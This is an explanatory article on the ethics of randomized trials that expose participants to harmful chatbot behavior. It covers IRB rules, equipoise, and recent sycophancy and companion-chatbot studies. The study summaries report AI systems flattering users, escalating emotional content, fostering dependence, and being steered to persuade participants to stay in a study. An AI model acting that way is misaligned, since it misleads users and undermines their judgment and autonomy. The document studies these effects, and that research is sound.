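# Research ethics for field trials that expose people to potentially harmful AI behavior

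## What these trials are and how research on people is reviewed

To find out whether a chatbot's behavior harms people, researchers sometimes run an experiment that randomly assigns who is exposed to it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment with 800 people from an online panel. Each participant discussed a quarrel from their own life with a chatbot over eight rounds of typed conversation, in a survey that took about 20 minutes and paid $4. The chatbot had instructions to treat whatever the user did as justified for some participants and as wrong for others. On seven-point scales, participants who got the flattering version ended up about one point surer that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends, than those who got the other version. Afterwards the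 researchers told all participants which version they had talked to and that its opinion of them had been assigned at random.

This is a randomized controlled trial (RCT), which randomly assigns participants to conditions called arms. Each version of the chatbot is one arm. The flattering version is a harmful-exposure arm because the researchers gave the AI a behavior they suspected was harmful: sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or validate users more than the facts or their interests warrant. An experiment is a field trial when people use the AI in or near everyday conditions, often for days or weeks. The shortest such studies last about twenty minutes and take place inside a survey window.

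In the quarrel study, the AI in the comparison arm was instructed to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore measure the difference between a flattering AI and a critical one, and without a neutral baseline they cannot show how much of that difference came from the flattery. It is also not obvious which arm was harder on participants, since someone who had behaved well in the quarrel could still be assigned to the critical AI.

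### Why chance has to decide

A survey of heavy users would have trouble showing whether a chatbot causes harm, though it would be cheaper than a trial and wouldn't expose anyone to potentially harmful AI behavior. Suppose it found that people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot are lonelier than people who don't. The chatbot may have made them lonely, but lonely people may also seek out chatbots, or something else, such as a divorce, may have led to both the loneliness and the heavy use. Statisticians can adjust only for the differences they measured.

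Random assignment doesn't depend on whether someone is lonely or recently divorced, so with enough participants the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Any later difference between them comes either from what each group was assigned or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for this kind of research, calls random assignment the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available. That overstates the case a little, since the same entry lists fallbacks for when no trial is feasible, such as comparing people just either side of a cutoff like a chatbot's minimum age. These fallbacks also matter ethically, because a trial that exposes people to harm is harder to defend when a safer method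 would answer the question.

Events during a trial can also weaken the comparison that randomization set up. Over several weeks, people in the comparison arm can use a flattering commercial chatbot on their own phones, which makes the two arms' exposure more similar. People whom the trial's chatbot upsets may quit, and because those who stay are hardier, the results can hide the harm the researchers are trying to detect.

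Most RCTs of AI do not set out to make anything worse. In a trial of a therapy chatbot, the researchers hope that its users will improve, and they worry that it will fail or backfire, or that the comparison arm will go without help. Performance trials give some people an AI system and test whether they write better code or reach better diagnoses. Researchers often call these "uplift" studies, but they also use that word for tests of whether AI would help someone build a weapon. In a harmful-exposure trial, by contrast, the researchers themselves write the instructions that make the chatbot flatter people, manipulate them or invite a personal bond. If their hypothesis is right, some participants will end up worse off than if they had been assigned to the other arm.

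### What an ethics board weighs

In the United States, the ethics of research on people is based on the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979 under a 1974 law. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report names three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to; the requirement of informed consent comes from this principle. Beneficence means avoiding harm and getting the most benefit for the least risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it.

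Beneficence, as the commission interpreted it, can permit harmful-exposure arms. The commission wrote that even "avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and that people may run some risk while researchers learn it. It also accepted that the interests of others can occasionally be enough to justify a risk, provided that the participants' rights are protected. A harmful-exposure trial needs that allowance because participants assigned to the manipulative chatbot get little benefit beyond the fee. Reviewers should still ask whether the research needs human subjects at all, cut the risks to what the research objective requires, and be exceptionally demanding wherever serious impairment is possible. Whether researchers must also be in equipoise, meaning uncertain which arm is better for participants, is a separate question.

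The principle of justice applies to recruitment. The commission objected to choosing people for their easy availability or their "manipulability" when neither is related to the problem under study. Members of paid online panels are easily available, but many of them presumably use chatbots too and stand to gain from the findings. Manipulability is a harder case because it is central to what a trial of a manipulative chatbot studies. Researchers most need to know about the people most open to manipulation, but the principle of respect also requires researchers to protect them.

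The Common Rule turns these principles into regulation, and it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). HHS and fifteen other federal departments and agencies published a major revision in 2017, with general compliance required from January 2019. The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, which leaves out most of what companies do with their own products. An A/B test is a company's randomized comparison of two or more versions of a product on its own users, usually without telling them. It has the same basic design as the quarrel experiment, and it usually doesn't need approval from an ethics board.

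Covered research goes to an institutional review board (IRB), which other countries call a research ethics committee. The board has at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one from outside the institution. Members with a conflicting interest stay out of the review. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. To approve a study, it must find that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefit for participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also checks that participants are selected fairly and that the researchers will seek consent and protect privacy. Where appropriate, the research plan must include monitoring of the data to keep participants safe.

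Under the Code of Federal Regulations, IRBs should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study among its risks. In the quarrel study, people who used the flattering version rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher than the others did. A company could take that as a reason to build more flattering chatbots. An IRB should not count that possibility as a risk of the study, although it may consider the importance of knowing that flattery makes people less willing to apologize.

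### Minimal risk and the three routes

How much scrutiny a study gets depends largely on whether it poses more than minimal risk. A study poses no more than minimal risk if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests.

| Route | Which studies take it | Who decides | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
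| Exempt | Those that fit a category listed in the rule | No full IRB review; in some cases an IRB checks the privacy protections only | No continuing review by default |
| Expedited | Minimal-risk studies of a type on a published federal list | The IRB's chair or one or more experienced members, who can approve but cannot refuse | No continuing review by default |
| Full board | Other studies that the rule covers | A majority of the members at a meeting, with most of the board and at least one nonscientist present | Review at least once a year while the trial runs |

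Chatbots make "daily life" a difficult standard to apply when judging risk. Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, and they checked that the flattering chatbot in their trial endorsed users about as often as commercial ones do. A researcher can therefore argue that the flattering arm exposed participants to nothing worse than ordinary use of a commercial chatbot.

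That argument is fairly good for a single short chat. But common exposure is not necessarily safe, and on this reading the threshold for minimal risk rises whenever commercial chatbots become riskier. The definition also doesn't specify whose daily life counts, and someone who has never used a companion chatbot does not ordinarily encounter its risks. The argument doesn't apply to a trial whose chatbot manipulates people in ways that no product on the market does.

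### Why a short chat may be exempt and a month may not

Among the exempt categories, the one that matters most for chatbot studies is research with "benign behavioral interventions". To qualify under the Code of Federal Regulations, a study must meet all of these conditions:

- The participants are adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and to the collection of data.
- The researchers collect data only through spoken or written responses, including data entry, or through audio or video recording.
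- The records do not readily identify anyone, or disclosure could not reasonably damage a participant's legal position, finances, job prospects, education or reputation, or an IRB has checked the privacy protections.
- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It is unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact, and the researchers have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.
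- If the researchers deceive participants about the nature or purpose of the study, the participants have agreed in advance to being misled or kept unaware.

The regulation sets no time limit for "brief". In nonbinding guidance posted by HHS (2017), a committee that advises the health secretary proposed a few minutes to a few hours, all on a single day. In one of the committee's examples, nursing homes play music in patients' rooms every night for two weeks. The committee called the music benign but still ruled out the exemption, because two weeks is not brief. By that standard, a month with any chatbot is also too long. Data collection may run longer than the intervention, but researchers could not count the month as data collection alone, because the conversation in a chatbot trial is usually both. Where the two are hard to separate, the committee wanted the whole activity to be brief.

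A 20-minute chat is short enough, but it is less clearly "harmless", because the researchers themselves predict that flattery will damage people's judgment. Their best answer is that the effect will be small and that they will undo it in the debriefing, when they explain the experiment afterwards. But the HHS committee refused the exemption in another of its examples, in which college students use a simulated dating app and a member of the research team, posing as a prospective date, rejects them all. The students know beforehand that the researchers are withholding something, but the committee still refused because many would feel shame or humiliation, both at the rejection and at the debriefing. A chatbot that condemns someone's conduct in a real quarrel seems closer to that case than to the regulation's own examples, which include online games and puzzles. Cheng and colleagues limited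 the stakes by asking for fairly minor conflicts. They report that Stanford's IRB approved the study but don't say by which route.

Studies of teenagers cannot use this exemption, although concern about companion chatbots is often about teenagers. A trial that does not qualify can still be run, but an IRB has to review it first. A trial in which people spend a month using a chatbot built to manipulate them would probably need review by the full board.

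### The 2026 guidelines for trials of AI

IRBs judge whether a trial is acceptable and leave most questions of method to researchers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, tries to supply common methods. It has five principles, four of which come from a standard textbook on experiments. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it claims to measure, such as dependence on a chatbot rather than enjoyment of it. Internal validity is whether the AI caused the difference between the trial's arms. External validity is about which other people, settings and AI systems the result applies to, and statistical conclusion validity is about whether the numbers support the claim. The fifth principle, adapted from open-science standards, covers transparency and whether others can check and repeat the work.

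These principles are meant to help researchers get a true answer, and only a few of the 33 guidelines under them address participants' safety. Under Guideline 21, researchers should name possible harms in advance, including over-reliance and psychological effects, measure them the same way in every arm, and treat uneven dropout as a warning sign. An average can also hide harm to a subgroup (Guideline 8). Guideline 28 requires researchers to follow IRB rules, obtain informed consent with comprehension checks, and, if they use deception, get a board's approval and debrief participants. Guideline 31 calls for a contact person and a clear way to withdraw.

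The document mainly concerns performance trials, and some of its advice fits badly when the AI is the suspected hazard. Guideline 28 suggests offering the comparison group access to the AI after the study, as a matter of fairness. In a trial of a manipulative chatbot, that would mean offering the chatbot to people who had not been exposed to it. For new causal claims, the guidelines also recommend a statistical significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. With the stricter threshold, a trial needs roughly 300 people per arm instead of roughly 175 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Besides costing more money, the larger trial would put about 125 more people in the harmful-exposure arm. A research team has to weigh that against the waste of exposing anyone in a trial too small to settle the question.

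Guideline 32 includes stopping rules, which are conditions fixed in advance for pausing or ending a trial, but they are based on data quality: suspiciously fast answers, duplicate internet addresses, and too many people leaving one arm. None of the 33 guidelines calls for an independent board to watch for harm, or for written steps to follow when a participant shows signs of danger. The suggested time for answering a participant's message is 24 to 48 hours, which is fine for a question about payment but far too slow for someone in crisis. Unless its IRB asked for more, a team could follow every guideline and have nobody ready to respond immediately to a participant in crisis.

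## What recent trials exposed people to and what they found

In the quarrel experiment, each person had one short chat with the AI. Other trials lasted days or weeks, and in one of them the researchers could raise or lower the chatbot's friendliness in measured steps. The average harms in these longer trials were small. But several of the trials can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, and some teams removed the chatbot behavior most likely to hurt someone.

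### One conversation, and what to compare it with

Cheng and colleagues published the final version of the quarrel study in *Science* in March 2026. It covers three experiments, including the live chat, with 2,405 people in total. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people each imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is at fault. The voters had blamed the person whose role the participants took, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Each participant then read a reply that either defended or criticized that person's behavior.

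People who read the defense rated themselves more in the right by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.5 in the other, compared with about 1 point in the live chat. People may be harder to sway about their own quarrels because they have usually made up their minds. When participants wrote to the other party in the imagined dispute, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read the defense. A warmer tone didn't change people's judgments of the dispute. Telling them that a human had written the reply didn't either, so labeling a flattering reply as AI is unlikely to protect anyone.

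None of the experiments had a neutral version of the AI because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Ben M. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the comparison has a wider problem, because someone who doesn't take a quarrel to a chatbot will probably take it to a spouse or a friend, who may flatter them just as much. Even the finding that chatbots affirm users about 49 percent more often than people do comes from comparing chatbots with Reddit users and advice columnists, not users' friends.

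That objection doesn't invalidate the experiment's result. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to know how they differ, and the experiment measured that. But the experiment can't show that people with a flattering chatbot end up worse off than people without one.

### Three weeks of flattery

A team from Oxford and Stanford, including two of the quarrel study's researchers, then ran a trial with better comparison groups (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*). They recruited a sample of 1,400 US adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI. All three chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because language models tend to flatter even without instructions to do so,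 the neutral version drafted each reply and then removed any validation in a second pass.

People in the chatbot arms had 12 conversations over three weeks, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier ones. They picked from 16 topics about decisions of "questionable wisdom", such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical validation could leave the user worse off. Cheng and colleagues had instead asked for fairly minor conflicts, to limit distress. Riskier topics make an effect easier to detect, but they also increase the potential harm to people in the flattering arm. Those people got more self-focused advice than people in the other arms and reported stronger intentions to act on it.

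The effects were small. Over the three weeks, people in the flattering group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They spent no less time with other people. They were still more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives.

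Ibrahim and colleagues named four primary outcomes in advance, and only the preference for AI advice showed a clear effect. Flattery did not measurably change people's intellectual humility, how well they felt other people understood them, or how favorably they rated themselves against the average person. Satisfaction with social life, which gives the paper its title, was an exploratory measure. The result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but another team should replicate it before anyone relies on it heavily.

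The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, while the researchers tracked social satisfaction and the preference for AI advice during the three weeks. The main results therefore compare flattering AI with neutral AI. They don't show whether using flattering AI for three weeks leaves people less satisfied with their friends than using no chatbot.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering and neutral AI in a single conversation about a conflict. The flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions in the quarrel study, so both results can be right. Still, the null result suggests that the gap in the quarrel study arose partly because the critical AI made people doubt themselves.

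### How a steering vector sets the dose

Ibrahim and colleagues compared three styles of chatbot, so their trial can't show how the effect changes as a behavior gets stronger. Measuring that requires varying the behavior's strength in steps, like the dose in a drug trial. Written instructions give only rough control, because "be very warm" is not twice as strong as "be warm" and a participant can talk the chatbot out of its role. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the chatbot's internal calculations instead.

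A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, which it passes to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of numbers, of the same length, that researchers add to the activations at one chosen layer. If *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the vector, the next layer receives

*h* + λ*v*

where the multiplier λ (lambda) is the dose. At zero, the model behaves as it normally would. With a positive λ it shows more relationship-seeking behavior, meaning that it invites a personal bond by claiming feelings, talking about itself and showing interest in the user. With a negative λ it becomes colder and more formal.

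To find the vector, the team used language models to generate about 16,000 training examples. Each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same conversation. The team adjusted *v*, without changing the model itself, until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They trained 32 candidate vectors and chose one that changed the behavior strongly with little loss of coherence. The chosen vector acts at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

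The team then checked that the dose worked as intended. In a test with 297 people, the chatbot was rated steadily warmer and more personal as λ increased. In a simulation, users demanded halfway through a conversation that the chatbot change its style. Chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered chatbots shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The steered chatbots in this simulation used a λ of ±1.5, which is stronger than any dose in the main trial, so the weaker doses may have been easier to override.

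The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. On a standard test, its sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting to 89 percent at the warmest. People who got a warmer chatbot in the trial therefore probably got a more flattering one too, and the results can't fully separate the effects of the two behaviors.

### Liking and wanting over a month

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues signed up 2,028 UK adults, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, from −1 to +1. They also randomized whether people talked about their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and came back about a month later.

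The researchers borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure people get from something, and wanting, the drive to have more of it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. The researchers measured liking by asking participants to rate how likeable and engaging each conversation was. They measured wanting mainly by asking participants each week how much they agreed that they felt sad the conversations were over.

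In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to find the relationship-seeking chatbots a little less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

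People wanted the chatbot more as the month went on. Their sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. People who used relationship-seeking AI also relied on the chatbot a little more and ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. These effects peaked at a dose of +0.5, which is closer to typical 2025 commercial models than +1 is. At the highest dose, people seem to have found the friendliness off-putting.

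At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose whether to say goodbye to the chatbot. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44 percent of participants did it. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the longer or shorter study. The average rate did not differ clearly between the warm and cold versions.

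For 23 percent of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting rose. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of dependency forming, and estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 who get relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI. When the conversations are also emotional, they estimate one for every 11. These figures need some caution because the classification depends on the direction of each person's trend, so a slight drift can count the same as a steep one. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad that something pleasant is ending without being dependent on it.

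The "relationship-avoiding" chatbots were versions that the researchers had made colder than the original model. As in the quarrel study, the main comparison is between two chatbots altered in opposite directions, so the difference will tend to look larger than one between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one.

After four weeks, the warm versions had no detectable effect on either of two combined scores, one covering depression, anxiety and general well-being and the other covering loneliness and social contact. The estimated effect on the first score was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which makes a sizable average harm or benefit over a month unlikely. However, people who discussed their emotional lives ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse on the first score than people who discussed policy.

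People's beliefs changed more than their health did. With relationship-seeking AI, people rated the chatbot 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They also became about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious. Researchers planning a debriefing would have to decide whether to correct that belief.

The trial also included weekly persuasion tasks, which were closer to manipulation. Participants and the chatbot discussed moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether the participants were willing to continue in the study. Kirk and colleagues plan to report those results in another paper. The task about continuing deserves particular attention from an ethics board, because research participants must be free to leave.

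### Voice, time spent and a missing control group

An earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested ordinary ChatGPT alongside versions with altered voices. The researchers asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a subject (a personal topic each day, a non-personal one, or anything the participant liked). An IRB approved the experiment.

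Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized slightly less. Every group had a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The paper is best known for finding that people who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Participants averaged about 5 minutes a day, but one person averaged nearly 28. Although the trial was randomized, it did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, so this finding is no stronger than one from a survey of heavy users.

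In the randomized comparisons, the voice versions did slightly better than text. People assigned the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than people assigned text. This comparison is flawed because the researchers adjusted for daily use, and the engaging voice had itself led people to talk longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 4 for text. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can hide part of the treatment's effect or make an effect appear where there is none.

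In the MIT trial, Fang and colleagues found that people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who talked about whatever they liked. This fits the small decline in emotional health that Kirk and colleagues found in the UK trial. The results on attachment differed, with personal conversations associated with less dependence on the chatbot in the MIT trial and more reliance on it in the UK trial. This may be because the comparison groups differed. The MIT trial compared set daily questions on personal topics, such as gratitude, with free conversation, while the UK trial compared them with debates about government policy.

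### Trials that turned the hazard down

Two other trials tested chatbots that give personal advice, and neither team set out to make its chatbot harmful. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran the larger one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and reported it in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They had 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 60 percent of the hobby group. The rate stayed above 60 percent even when the stakes were high.

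The advice didn't make people feel better. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, and by the follow-up the two groups felt the same.

Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals who got worse. In every condition, including the hobby group, roughly 6 to 8 percent of participants moved into the clinical range on a short screening test for depression or anxiety and got noticeably worse. In a sample this size, that is well over a hundred people. Researchers who had no control group, or who watched only the harmful-exposure arm, could easily mistakenly blame the chatbot for all of these cases.

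To protect participants, the researchers had a second AI model check each of the chatbot's messages before the participant saw it. If this filter classified the advice as harmful, the chatbot had to write a new reply. On later review, 0.09 percent of the messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. Measured against the standard it was trained on, the filter was 96 percent accurate at telling clearly safe advice from clearly harmful advice. That standard was somewhat unreliable, because the experts who rated the training examples often disagreed about what counted as harmful.

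The filter also limits the trial's results to GPT-4o with a safeguard that the public product did not have. The researchers note this limit and say they chose a single structured conversation partly for ethical reasons. They also decided against assigning people to more or less severe problems, which they thought would be very hard to justify.

Google DeepMind researchers faced a similar trade-off in September 2026. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a long intake survey, and the third had no information about the user. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the researchers noticed the chatbot escalating the emotional content of conversations, so they rewrote the instructions for all three versions to stop it. This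 made participants safer, but the main trial could no longer measure the effects of such escalation, which may still occur in commercial chatbots.

How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on what it knew about them. This trial had no group without a chatbot either, so other causes could have contributed to the changes over time. The other trials also point to modest effects of personalization. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made little difference to most outcomes. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 74 to 78 percent.

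### Who took part and what protected them

The table compares the trials. Procedural details often appear only in appendices and supplements, so a dash doesn't mean that a team took no precautions.

| Trial | Participants | Exclusions | Exposure | Reviewing body | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800 US adults | No past conflict similar to the four examples; failed attention check | One chat in a 20-minute survey | Stanford IRB | Fairly minor conflicts; debriefing |
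| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | 1,400 US adults recruited, 1,364 analyzed | Failed attention check; implausibly fast answers | 12 chats over three weeks | Stanford IRB | None described in the main text beyond informed consent |
| Kirk and colleagues, four-week trial | 2,028 UK adults | Failed attention or engagement check | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | UK AI Security Institute's own process; Oxford Internet Institute ethics committee | Button to stop a chat and alert researchers; weekly and final debriefings |
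| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, average age 40 | — | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | An IRB | — |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | Suspected of writing messages with AI | One 20-minute chat | UK Civil Service research framework | Live filter; warning to treat advice with caution; details of mental health support |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people from an online panel | Too few or too uniform survey answers; missed sessions | 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days | Internal ethics board | Instructions revised after pilot; debriefing; option to delete data |

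Almost all the exclusions in the table protect data quality, and none screens out people with depression or a recent crisis. Some of these people must have taken part, and Luettgau and colleagues tracked participants who scored in the clinical range at the start of the trial. But nobody recruited enough of them, or exposed them for long enough, to learn how a harmful chatbot affects them in particular.

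### What an average can hide

A trial can find no average effect even if a few people are badly hurt. Suppose one participant in fifty got worse by two standard deviations, a severe decline, and nobody else changed. The average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is inside the confidence interval Kirk and colleagues report for emotional health.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. About 800 people in that trial got one of the two relationship-seeking doses. Even if none of them had been seriously harmed, a true rate as high as about 1 in 270 would be consistent with that result at the usual 5 percent level. At that rate, a product with a million similar users could harm more than 3,000 of them, and the trial would probably have given no warning.

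The participants also used the chatbots differently from the people of most concern. They talked for a few minutes a day, usually about set topics, and the researchers paid them to come back. Someone in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours at night because they have nobody else to talk to. Luettgau and colleagues warn against extending their findings to vulnerable people or to prolonged use. The trials provide some mixed evidence about who is more susceptible. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery affected people with weaker social ties about as much as anyone else, but in exploratory analyses Fang and colleagues found more loneliness among people who form strong emotional attachments.

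None of these trials set out to study teenagers. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, younger adults followed the chatbot's advice more often than older ones, but that comparison began at age 18, and researchers can't assume the trend continues down to 14. Teenagers are still forming the friendships that a companion chatbot might displace, so a month of use could affect them in ways that wouldn't show up in surveys of adults with settled social lives. Testing this with the same method would mean randomly assigning teenagers to a chatbot that the researchers suspect is bad for them.

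## When it is acceptable to assign people to a chatbot suspected of harm

Doctors who run drug trials have long faced a similar problem. A doctor is supposed to give each patient the best treatment available, but a randomized trial assigns treatments by chance. If the doctor already believes one of two drugs is better, half the patients will get the one the doctor considers worse. Medical ethicists usually consider such a trial acceptable only in equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better.

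### Whose uncertainty counts

Charles Fried introduced the idea of equipoise in 1974. In his version, which *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) summarizes, a doctor may offer a patient a place in a trial only if that doctor is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that almost no trial could meet this standard if equipoise means that the evidence for two treatments balances exactly. He called this exact balance theoretical equipoise, and a hunch or an encouraging early result is enough to upset it. Researchers design a trial because they have some reason to think the new treatment will work, so they usually lose equipoise before the first patient enrolls.

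Freedman instead proposed clinical equipoise, which exists when competent experts disagree about which treatment is preferable and each side accepts that the other has some evidence. He held that an ethical trial must start with clinical equipoise between all its arms, and that its design must make it reasonable to expect that a successful trial would settle the dispute. A researcher may strongly prefer one arm, and even want it for a family member, as long as responsible colleagues prefer the other. But if no expert supports an arm, the trial is unethical. Freedman's example was Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy that its supporters wanted researchers to test.

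### Why a harmful-exposure arm fails both versions

A researcher who expects a chatbot to harm people is not in equipoise in Fried's sense, even if the researcher is unsure whether the harm is real. Suppose a team thinks there is a 60 percent chance that flattery harms users and a 40 percent chance that it makes no difference. The team is uncertain, but it has no reason to think that the flattering arm might turn out better.

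Whether a trial arm fails Freedman's version of equipoise depends on the chatbot's behavior. Experts disagree about friendly, companion-like chatbots. Kirk and colleagues report that some researchers emphasize better mood and less loneliness, while others worry about dependence and people withdrawing from each other. A trial of a moderately friendly chatbot could therefore be in clinical equipoise. It is harder to find an expert who would recommend a chatbot that endorses whatever the user did over one that gives an honest opinion. A chatbot built to manipulate people against their own interests is in the same position as Laetrile. If equipoise were always necessary, researchers could never test such a chatbot, even for five minutes and at trivial risk.

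Miller and Brody (2007) argue in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* that clinical equipoise combines two separate principles. The "honest null hypothesis" principle says researchers must investigate a worthwhile question whose answer is unknown. The "no inferior treatment" principle says they must not assign anyone to something known to be worse than the accepted treatment. Neither principle implies the other. Researchers comparing a new antidepressant with a placebo may not know whether the drug will beat the placebo, but they do know that the placebo group is going without drugs that work. A trial that exposes people to potentially harmful AI behavior can likewise address an open question while giving one group something inferior.

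Miller and Brody go further and say that a doctor's duty to provide the best treatment doesn't govern research at all. Randomized, blinded trials require doctors to assign drugs by chance and without knowing which drug each patient gets, which no doctor would do in ordinary care. Defenders of equipoise dispute this view, but researchers running a chatbot trial can usually rely on the weaker claim that members of an online panel haven't come for treatment, so researchers don't owe them the best available chatbot. Researchers still have a duty not to expose participants to excessive risk, but equipoise doesn't help them decide how much risk is excessive. A trial that recruits depressed people who want help is different, because those participants have come partly as patients.

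### Three ways to judge the risk

Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's component analysis requires equipoise for only part of a trial. A US national bioethics commission recommended it in 2001, and *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) sets out the steps. An ethics board first separates the procedures that might directly benefit participants from those that serve only the research. A potentially beneficial procedure must be in clinical equipoise and consistent with competent care, and its risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits for participants. For research-only procedures, the researchers must minimize the risks, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the knowledge they expect to gain. If participants belong to a vulnerable group, research-only procedures may carry no more than a minor increase over minimal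 risk.

A manipulative chatbot offers participants no benefit, so a board using component analysis could approve assigning adults to it without equipoise. With teenagers, the researchers would have to show that the chatbot was at most slightly riskier than daily life, which would be difficult if it deliberately manipulated them for a month.

Whether an ethics board can approve the trial depends heavily on how it classifies the chatbot. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* covers trials that assign whole groups, such as schools or clinics, to conditions. Because an education program doesn't treat anyone in the medical sense, the statement broadens "therapeutic procedure" to include any part of the experimental intervention. If a board applied that definition to a manipulative chatbot, the chatbot would have to meet the equipoise requirement,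 and the trial would fail it.

Miller and Brody object that component analysis can lead to different verdicts on the same risk. For example, leaving depressed people untreated for six weeks might be acceptable in a brain-imaging study but not in a placebo-controlled drug trial. The same objection applies to chatbots, because a design that might help its users could face a stricter test than one that certainly won't.

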